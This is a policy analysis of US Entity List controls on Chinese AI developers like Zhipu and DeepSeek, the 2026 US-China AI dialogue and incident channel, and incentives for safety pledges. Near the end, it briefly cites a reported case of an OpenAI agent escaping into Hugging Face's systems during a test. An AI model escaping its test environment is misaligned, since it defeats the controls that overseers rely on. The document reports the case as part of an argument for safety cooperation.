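| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Chief executive signed in Beijing, chief scientist in Venice, nobody in Shanghai | Nobody signed in Beijing or Shanghai |

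Staying off the list has evidently not been enough to bring DeepSeek into closer contact with Western safety organisations. The listing may still have harmed Zhipu. Zhipu was already more outward-looking than DeepSeek before BIS acted, so its foreign contacts could have fallen considerably since then and still exceed DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek is also an imperfect comparison because it has been under suspicion for most of the period. An American lawyer who had read the State Department official's accusation in 2025 might have advised a client to treat DeepSeek almost as if BIS had listed it.

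Since June 2026, anyone planning a joint project with DeepSeek has also had to allow for BIS publishing the listing at short notice. An American researcher could legally send DeepSeek the first half of an unpublished test method and then need a licence to send the rest. A postponed listing may therefore discourage some of the same contacts as a published one, even though the law still allows them. It can't fully explain DeepSeek's reticence, because the company ignored the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2025, months before outsiders knew about the committee's decision.

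### The trade truce and the Affiliates Rule

The Affiliates Rule followed a similar course. BIS issued it on 30 September 2025 and suspended it for a year from 10 November, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, in October. The trade truce was also due to expire in November 2026. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) reports that the two governments extended the truce by two months in September 2026 and left technology restrictions, among other questions, for later. BIS then moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027.

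BIS gave no reason for the extension in its notice, which Kessler signed. But the dates match those of the truce so closely that the suspension is almost certainly part of it.

The rule will apply again when the suspension ends unless BIS acts further, and BIS plans to consider the public's comments in future rulemaking. Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting to maintain the truce, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but BIS would still have to extend the suspension.

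If the rule returned, it would affect Zhipu's subsidiaries and partners more than DeepSeek, which BIS hasn't listed. An American safety group that wanted to work with a small Chinese start-up would first have to find out whether listed companies owned at least half of it. That work may be enough to end discussion of an unfunded project.

The US government continued to put pressure on Chinese technology companies in other ways during the truce. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies about a week before the Reuters report. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the administration tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, which he described as second-tier, was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy with a licence.

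BIS used the Entity List again in November, against Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia. Listing companies outside China let the Commerce Department act against suspected diversion of AI chips without naming any of the Chinese companies it had held back. The administration's restraint seems to have been limited to keeping well-known Chinese companies off the Entity List.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

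While BIS held off on the listings, the two governments began to talk about AI risk. During trade consultations in the United States, they held what China's commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent, who met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that week, said the United States had proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

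Trump and Xi made the arrangement official at their Washington summit on 24 September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and said the next exchange would take place by November. The governments also agreed to set up a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same two points in Beijing's terms, without "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the governments had separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

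Trump was less enthusiastic in public. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was America's guardrail.

In the WeChat commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？*, Wang Zhiyuan (2026) suggests that a near-accident prompted the talks. CNN had reported on 18 September that American special forces came close to boarding a Chinese cargo ship in the spring after an AI chatbot wrongly concluded that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. A senior analyst caught the error at the last moment. The New York talks took place two days after the report, which is little time to devise a new channel, and Wang acknowledges that neither government has linked the incident to the talks. But officials had probably known about the incident for months, and it shows why such a channel might be useful.

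A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told 玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, that time had been short in September and that the governments would take up specific questions in November. The commentary suggested that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then need to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a government failed to report one.

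Bessent's expectations for November overlapped with these. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said he expected the governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments had chosen to discuss model testing and incident warnings, the subjects that export law makes hardest for an American company to discuss with Zhipu.

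A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what either government should do after an alert. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in the article that cooperation might begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

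### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC they thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but also said they "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he spoke against global rules that could hold back AI, while Xi called for the two countries to work together on its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

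The most concrete result concerned military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition over AI would not affect this (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A rule about military decisions does not address those cyberattacks, which are closer to the concerns that American testers have raised about GLM-5.3.

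It is unclear whether officials held the promised November round separately from the Shenzhen summit. Yonhap had taken the White House's wording to mean the summit itself, so the leaders' conversation there may have been the promised round. But a photo caption published with Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) on 24 November, five days after the summit, still described the next dialogue as due that month. Neither government is known to have published anything from Shenzhen on testing methods or on how the incident channel will work.

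Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That was also the main subject of the Seoul commitments.

### Whether companies have a role

Neither government has publicly given companies a role in the dialogue or the incident channel. But the governments could hardly run the channel without companies, which build most of the models that might cause an incident and would usually know about it first. If Zhipu follows its stated policy of notifying a regulator, its report could in principle reach Washington through Beijing. It isn't known whether DeepSeek has a similar policy.

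The channel might also help when an American company finds a dangerous flaw in Zhipu's model. The company could tell the US government, which could alert Beijing, and officials there could contact Zhipu. This would be slower than a direct message, but the company wouldn't have to decide alone whether its warning was an export. The US government would send the technical details itself instead of having to license the company to send them.

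However, the channel may not cover such a case. EconoTimes describes it as a way for a government to report serious incidents involving its own models. A flaw that an American company finds in a Chinese model before anyone has exploited it might not count as an incident.

Some American executives want a broader system. On 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed to the UN Security Council that governments start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later a global alert system. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. Both companies were asking governments to build such a system, though they could presumably contribute to it.

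Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told 玉渊谭天 that his state could start cooperating with China while the federal government moved more slowly. California is home to several leading American developers, so it could be a good place to begin. But a state can't issue export licences, so its help would be more useful for meetings and pledges than for technical work with Zhipu.

### Whether restraint on listings made the talks possible

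The truce is a good explanation for the AI dialogue, which officials started within the trade consultations. The same two men, Bessent and He, led both. It is harder to show that postponing the listings contributed, because the truce also involved tariff cuts, American farm exports and supplies of Chinese minerals. No official is known to have said that China would have refused to discuss AI if BIS had listed DeepSeek.

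China also kept talking to the United States despite considerable American pressure. On 8 September 2026, according to Wang, three US government bodies accused six Chinese AI companies of "distillation", training a model on the output of someone else's model. The Chinese government responded to the accusation and still attended the New York talks less than two weeks later. The chip restrictions of 16 November did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. Zhipu and the Beijing academy were on the Entity List throughout, so existing listings of Chinese AI organisations did not prevent talks between the governments.

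Beijing might still have rejected more than 100 new listings at once. CXMT and the other chip companies matter a great deal to China's plans for technological independence, and China has broken off talks before, as it did on counternarcotics in 2022. Kessler and his colleagues evidently thought the risk was real. Their restraint probably helped to maintain the truce, which gave the AI dialogue a starting point, but this does not establish that the dialogue depended on DeepSeek staying off the list.

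The distillation accusations could make it harder for Washington to keep postponing the listings. BIS wouldn't need a new law to list a company for copying American models, because the existing legal test is broad enough. Congress could also require such listings, which would prevent the administration from postponing them for the sake of a trade deal.

Listing DeepSeek alone, while the rest of the truce held, would be the clearest test of whether the AI dialogue depends on Washington holding back listings. If the dialogue continued as before, Washington's restraint had probably mattered little to it. If Beijing suspended the dialogue but kept buying soybeans, the listing would be the obvious reason.

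## Whether listings weaken the incentive to join safety pledges

If BIS listed DeepSeek, other Chinese developers would reassess their own risk of being listed. That risk doesn't deter every company from signing safety pledges, since MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments within weeks of Zhipu's listing. It could still deter an undecided developer, depending on what the company expects to gain by signing and how much of that gain a listing would take away.

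### What a company gains and pays

A Chinese developer that signs an international safety pledge looks somewhat more responsible, which may help it sell to foreign companies and governments. It may also gain access, such as invitations to dialogues and contact with foreign testing institutes. In return, it has to employ safety staff, use computing power for tests and sometimes delay a release. It also takes a political risk at home by making promises to foreign governments that its own government has not asked for.

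For a Chinese company, keeping a safety pledge is probably politically riskier than signing one. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment examined the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new network of Chinese institutes that work on AI risk. Carnegie judged that the government backed the network mainly so that China could take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. A company can therefore present its signature as good for China's standing abroad, but it would find it harder to justify holding back a competitive model because of a promise made in Seoul.

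### An example with invented numbers

Suppose signing a pledge gives a company access worth 10, which it loses entirely if BIS lists it. Signing and keeping the pledge costs 8. A listing costs the company another 100 in lost suppliers and partners. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

If the chance of a listing is 10% whether or not the company signs, the access is worth 90% of 10 on average, or 9. That is more than 8, so the company signs. If the chance is 30%, the access is worth only 7, so the company doesn't sign. The 100 doesn't affect either decision, because the company is equally likely to lose it whether or not it signs.

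The loss of 100 from a listing affects the company's decision once signing changes the risk of being listed. If signing cuts that risk from 30% to 25%, the access has an expected value of 7.5, and avoiding a 5% chance of losing 100 is worth another 5. The total gain of 12.5 exceeds the cost of 8, so the company signs.

The company signs when 10(1 − *p*) + 100(*q* − *p*) is greater than 8, where *p* is the chance of a listing if it signs and *q* is the chance if it doesn't. The table also includes two cases in which signing changes the risk by one percentage point.

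| Chance of listing without signing | Chance of listing after signing | Value of access | Value of the change in risk | Total gain, against a cost of 8 | Does the company sign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 0 | 9 | Yes |
| 30% | 30% | 7 | 0 | 7 | No |
| 30% | 25% | 7.5 | 5 | 12.5 | Yes |
| 30% | 29% | 7.1 | 1 | 8.1 | Yes, narrowly |
| 10% | 11% | 8.9 | −1 | 7.9 | No, narrowly |

Because a listing costs so much more than the pledge, a change of one percentage point in the risk of a listing as a result of signing is enough to reverse the company's decision. If signing doesn't change the risk, the company stops signing once the chance of a listing reaches 20%.

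The example probably exaggerates what a listed company loses. Zhipu still has many foreign users and answers a Western non-profit's questions about its safety practices. If a listed company kept half of its access, a company facing a 30% risk of listing would expect a gain of 8.5 (70% of 10 plus 30% of 5) and would sign after all.

The cost of 8 also assumes that the company keeps its promises. For a company that signs and does little else, the cost might be only 2, and it would sign at any risk of listing below 80%. This would fit MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed soon after Zhipu's listing and then published no safety framework, although there are other explanations for their inaction. If signing alone costs so little, the number of signatories is a poor measure of the harm listings do, because a higher risk of listing could leave that number unchanged while companies put less work into keeping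 their promises.

### Whether signing lowers the risk

A company has little reason to believe that signing a safety pledge protects it from being listed. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned in guidance that it may list foreign companies for training AI models on behalf of organisations headquartered in China if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A developer can lower this risk without signing a pledge by turning down certain customers.

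A company's risk of being listed also depends partly on factors outside its control. BIS held back DeepSeek's listing for the sake of a trade truce, not because of anything DeepSeek did. A developer that expects trade policy to determine whether it is listed has no reason to spend money on a safety pledge as protection against listing.

Keeping a pledge could even slightly raise a company's risk of being listed. The Seoul commitments call for openness about severe risks, and an official preparing a case against a company could quote what it published. For example, when Zhipu warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at exploiting security flaws, it was also describing an ability that any military would want. BIS is not known to have used a safety disclosure against a company. In the example, though, a company facing a 10% risk would stop signing if it thought there was even a small chance that BIS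 would.

### The objection to rewarding a signature

A promise that is easy to make and that nobody checks should not protect a company from a security measure, even though making signatories less likely to be listed would strengthen the incentive to join. If signing gave protection, the companies with the most to fear from BIS would hurry to sign, and a signature would no longer be evidence that a company cared about safety. None of the three Chinese signatories has published the framework it promised, so a rule that rewarded signing would have protected all three anyway. Even a company that kept every promise could sell its models to the military, and careful testing might make them more useful there.

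This is a convincing argument against giving signatories a lower risk of listing, but a much weaker one against letting a listed company keep more of its safety contacts. In the example, a listed company keeps half its access, but its American suppliers still need licences. The incentive to sign recovers, and the government keeps all its restrictions on chips and other commercial goods.

### Four positions on listings and safety

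The officials who run the Entity List describe it mainly as a way to deny technology to foreign militaries. In the Bureau of Industry and Security release on the March 2025 listings, which included the Beijing academy's, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would not let adversaries use American technology "to bolster their own militaries". Kessler called the list a tool to "identify and cut off foreign adversaries". Neither mentioned safety pledges, but on this view a pledge is irrelevant, because an advanced chip is just as useful to an army whether or not its buyer has signed one. This argument is good for chips but weaker for a report on how to stop a chatbot from helping terrorists, because a military would gain little from such a report and it could protect Americans.

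Other BIS officials have claimed a broader purpose. Estevez spoke of shaping behaviour when BIS listed Zhipu, and his colleague Matthew Borman had used similar language the previous October about a Canadian company that BIS was removing. An agency that only wants to cut a company off can leave it on the list indefinitely, but one that wants to change the company's behaviour has to offer it something for changing. Sabatini and Isard (2025), in a Chatham House paper on sanctions, report a concern among scholars and policymakers that multiple or competing goals make sanctions less effective in the long run.

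Listed organisations argue that the US government is punishing those most willing to engage. The clearest example is the Beijing academy, which cited its safety dialogues in its defence and, according to Cheng (2025), compared AI to electricity as a resource that all of humanity shares. Its best argument is that a listing does more damage to a developer that has built foreign contacts than to one that has none. This would be true even if American officials did not know about the dialogues.

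But there is no sign that BIS chooses organisations because they engage on safety. The committee also approved listing DeepSeek, which has had less contact with Western safety groups than Zhipu, and it listed Huawei and SenseTime years before the Seoul text existed. The academy's argument is a better reason to limit the side effects of listings than it is evidence of unfair selection.

Some former American officials think the United States can pursue export controls and safety talks at the same time. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, described dialogue with China on AI as "self-preservation from a national security standpoint" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She argued that the United States learns from talks where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed. She knows export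 controls firsthand, having worked on enforcing them in China.

Chu also said that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptical senators, but it also gives Chinese engineers a good reason to say less. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a less adversarial case for regular contact in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, just after the September summit. They argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency forces them to.

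This view also has support in China. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) proposes more expert dialogues, better communication about AI incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. In another article, CISS cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and an open-source model from Zhipu helped to contain it. If that account is right, a listed company's work has already helped with an American safety failure. However, anyone can run Zhipu's open models, so its staff may not have been involved, and the incident is better evidence for the value of published work than for contact between people.

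In June 2026, Lin Jian of China's foreign ministry repeated Beijing's position that the United States misuses the list by stretching the concept of national security. The Chinese academic Hu Qimu told Global Times that such restrictions have done little to slow China's technology and have pushed companies to rely less on American suppliers. Hu's point is the best argument on Beijing's side because, if he is right, each listing leaves the United States with less to offer the next company in return for good behaviour.

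Beijing's strong objections cast doubt on Hu's claim, since a government has little reason to protest so often about a measure that doesn't work. The Chinese government has also proposed its own export controls on AI that can write malicious code, so it evidently accepts the principle of such controls. But the complaint about vagueness is fair in Zhipu's case, because BIS has not told the company what it would have to change.

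### When sanctions change behaviour

Most research on sanctions is about countries and covers measures much broader than the Entity List, so it applies to Zhipu only loosely. This research gives little reason to expect that pressure alone will work. Moret, who examined how governments use sanctions relief in negotiations, writes that whether sanctions work is contested, and that some studies find they succeed only about 10–25% of the time on measures such as changing a target's behaviour. Drezner, in *How not to sanction*, describes two prominent failures, the United Nations sanctions on Iraq between the Gulf wars and the American sanctions on Iran from 2018, in which the target suffered crippling economic damage but made no observable concessions.

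Whether sanctions succeed depends partly on who imposes them and what they want. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2019) advised American policymakers to expect more defiance from rivals than from allies, because rivals expect further conflict whatever they do and giving in damages their reputation. It also found that sanctions achieve modest aims, such as the release of a political prisoner, more often than ambitious ones, such as weakening a military.

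Zhipu's listing is unlikely to succeed, because it comes from the United States, China's main rival, and its stated purpose relates to the modernisation of China's armed forces. Persuading Zhipu to publish a safety framework would be a much more modest aim, and the company might agree if it got something in return, but BIS has never asked it to publish one.

A target can also adapt to sanctions without complying. *International Economic Sanctions*, a survey of cases from 1935 to 2022, finds that gradual escalation and weak enforcement make this easier. American controls on Chinese AI have also come in stages, and Zhipu now reportedly trains its models on Huawei's chips. As a company adapts, it has less to gain from removal from the Entity List and will do less to earn it.

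Sanctions change behaviour only if the target believes they will end once it complies. In a second report that year, CNAS argued that American offers of relief are persuasive only if the United States has a record of honouring them, and that its failures to follow through with Iran and Cuba had damaged that record. It urged officials to set out a credible path off the sanctions lists. *The shadow of sanctions* (Raynor, 2022) argues that sanctions need economic incentives as well as punishment to succeed, and that financial sanctions are complicated to lift.

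### Companies that got off the list

The best example of a listing that changed a company's behaviour is Sandvine, a Canadian company whose products governments had used to censor the internet and spy on activists. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed it in February 2024 and removed it that October. According to BIS's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), the company had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more. It had also replaced its leadership, created an ethics committee to review business decisions and promised to monitor misuse of its technology. Borman called the removal an example of how the list "may be used to shape corporate behavior".

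Sandvine had advantages that Zhipu lacks. It came from an allied country, and it could stop the conduct BIS had accused it of by leaving particular markets. The digital rights group Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms but noted that nobody yet knew whether they would last, and warned against removing companies from the list too early in future.

BIS has also accepted promises from a company in China, though in an easier case. On 10 November 2025 it removed from the Entity List the Chinese trading unit of the American electronics distributor Arrow and six other names linked to the group's Hong Kong business. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Lifted for Chinese Entities* reports that the decision rested partly on commitments to improve compliance with export rules. Trade politics may also have helped, as Akin Gump's *New Updates for 13-Nov-2025*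 (2025) shows that BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on the same day. Such promises can be more credible when a company has an American parent, which Zhipu does not.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed a Chinese company, Hefei Bitland, from the Entity List in the same rule as Sandvine. BIS said it did so because Hefei Bitland had dissolved.

Requesting removal takes too little paperwork to explain why companies stay on the Entity List. In *Entity List and Unverified List Requests* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security assumes that 20 organisations will ask it to remove or change an entry on either list, and that each will need about 15 hours to prepare its request, which is very little for a company of Zhipu's size. The small number of expected requests suggests that most listed organisations see little point in asking.

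### Written guidance from BIS

BIS could publish answers to common questions about safety work with listed organisations. No company or official is known to have formally proposed this for AI, but BIS already does it for other subjects. It answers five questions about listed universities, on matters from joint research to donations, and some of the answers draw fine distinctions. For example, a listed university's licence requirement covers its professors but not its students, although a student there is still a red flag for an employer.

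Similar guidance on AI could confirm that people may warn a listed developer of a dangerous flaw, and explain how much detail they may include. It could also cover reports that give only test results, details that researchers withhold from a paper for safety reasons, and remote use of a model for comparisons. BIS would not need to create a new exception if it concluded that the existing rules already allow these activities. The guidance would mainly help people who now avoid lawful contact because they are unsure whether it is lawful.

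BIS has previously used guidance to separate the harmless part of an organisation from the rest. It says that hospitals belonging to India's atomic energy department were "never intended to be" covered by the department's entries, although other branches of a listed organisation are. Zhipu's safety team would be harder to separate, because it presumably works closely with the engineers who train the models.

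Someone could abuse the guidance by labelling engineering advice as safety advice. A method that stops a model from losing track of its instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. BIS could reduce this risk with specific examples of what people may and may not send. Lawyers might also have a reason not to ask for guidance, because BIS could give a strict answer that ends contact people now treat as lawful.

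### A safety exception

An exception for safety work, modelled on the one for technical standards, would allow some exchanges that now need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the summary of its 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, that it wanted to keep export controls and "associated compliance concerns" from impeding American companies' participation in standards work. BIS therefore changed the rules partly because of over-compliance, which is also a problem for safety work.

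A safety exception could let an American tester send Zhipu the prompts that defeated its safeguards, explain the weakness and advise on how to fix it. The exception could exclude model weights, general training methods and anything to do with chips. It could also require the tester to send CAISI a copy, so that the government could see what was being shared without approving each message in advance.

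No government agency has publicly proposed such an exception, but one suggestion could expand use of the existing one. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, recommends appointing people to link unofficial US-China dialogues with each country's standards bodies. Li's aim is to help research influence policy, but these links could also bring more of the dialogues' technical work under the existing exception.

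The potential for abuse is greater than with guidance, because a technique that defeats the safeguards of Zhipu's model may also work on American models. WTTL's *Standards Export Control Rule Published* quotes an explanation that the earlier standards exceptions covered only "pretty low-level technology" to avoid leaks. A safety exception with the same limit would be easy to defend, but it might exclude the most useful reports.

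Access to models would be especially contentious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the coming US-China dialogue, notes that Chinese researchers consider access to a system necessary for assessing its safety, and that people in Washington can easily see this as pressure to share sensitive American technology. An exception limited to reports on the listed company's own model would avoid most of that dispute because it would not require sharing any American model.

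### Conditions for removal

BIS could tell a listed company what it would have to do to come off the list. Of the possible remedies, this is the closest to what the research recommends. Like CNAS, AidData's *US Sanctions and the Global South* calls for easier removal as a "credible exit ramp", but both discuss American sanctions in general, and neither proposes conditions for Chinese AI developers.

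For Zhipu, the conditions would have to address the accusation that it helps modernise China's military. BIS could ask it to refuse military and defence-industry customers, disclose large government contracts and let an auditor check both. BIS could not reasonably ask Zhipu to keep the military from using its open-weight models. Safety measures such as publishing a framework or giving outsiders access before a release could count in the company's favour, but they could not resolve the accusation about military support.

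Clear conditions for removal from the list would change the incentives considerably. If keeping a pledge costs a listed company 8% of what removal is worth to it, the pledge is worth keeping once it raises the chance of removal by more than 8 percentage points. At present, keeping a pledge probably does not affect that chance.

A company could abuse the arrangement by behaving well until BIS removed it and then returning to its old customers, a concern Access Now has raised about Sandvine. The committee's voting rules offer some protection, because it needs only a majority to put a company back on the list, although removal requires a unanimous vote. A department that agreed to remove Zhipu would therefore be taking a smaller risk than if relisting also required unanimity.

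The bigger obstacle may be in China. A Chinese company that publicly promised Washington not to serve China's military would probably get into serious trouble at home. CNAS's finding about rivals applies here, since giving in would embarrass both the company and Beijing. BIS could make the conditions easier to accept by negotiating them privately, but then other companies couldn't learn from them how to stay off the list.

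### Governments and third countries

If companies can't safely talk to each other, governments can do some of the talking for them. Tsinghua CISS wants stronger official communication about incidents. Asia Society expects a mix of technical contact between expert bodies, political oversight and narrow agreements on risks that both governments recognise, starting with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology. This goes beyond the existing government dialogue and its planned incident channel. Asia Society also argues that any agreement would need a way for developers to contribute, because their small technical teams have most of the expertise.

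The Entity List would still affect a government channel. CAISI is the natural American participant in technical talks, but China has no equivalent agency. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that includes the Beijing academy. Asia Society expects the academy's listing to make its participation "awkward". American officials could meet the association's unlisted members, but they would lose access to one of its few institutes that both build and test models.

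The US and Chinese governments held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but the channel did not continue under the next US administration. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the delegations, which were made up of general diplomats and security staff whose offices lacked the technical capacity or authority to deal with advanced models.

A government could abuse such a channel by withholding warnings or exploiting the flaws they describe. An American warning about a flaw in Zhipu's model would pass through Chinese officials, who could delay it or give the details to their own intelligence services before the company fixed the flaw. Chinese officials would have the same worry about warnings sent to Washington. The risk is smaller for problems that harm both countries, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons, because neither government gains much from leaving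 them unfixed.

Third countries could host work that people want to keep out of Washington and Beijing. Li recommends Singapore, whose government hosted a conference in April 2025 that led to a joint statement on AI safety research priorities, with 88 signatories from 11 countries. Li also argues that research cooperation continued despite the political freeze, citing twelve rounds of talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua since 2019. This is good evidence that meetings can continue, but Li does not distinguish between listed and unlisted organisations.

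Moving a meeting to Singapore removes the political problem of travelling to a listed host, and a British or Singaporean institute could test Zhipu's models before release with far fewer legal restrictions than an American one. Neither step changes the legal status of American technology, so a third-country institute that wanted to work with both sides would have to develop its own tests and keep good records of where they came from. That takes money and skilled staff, but Zhipu could then show the institute an unreleased model without waiting for the US government to change its rules.
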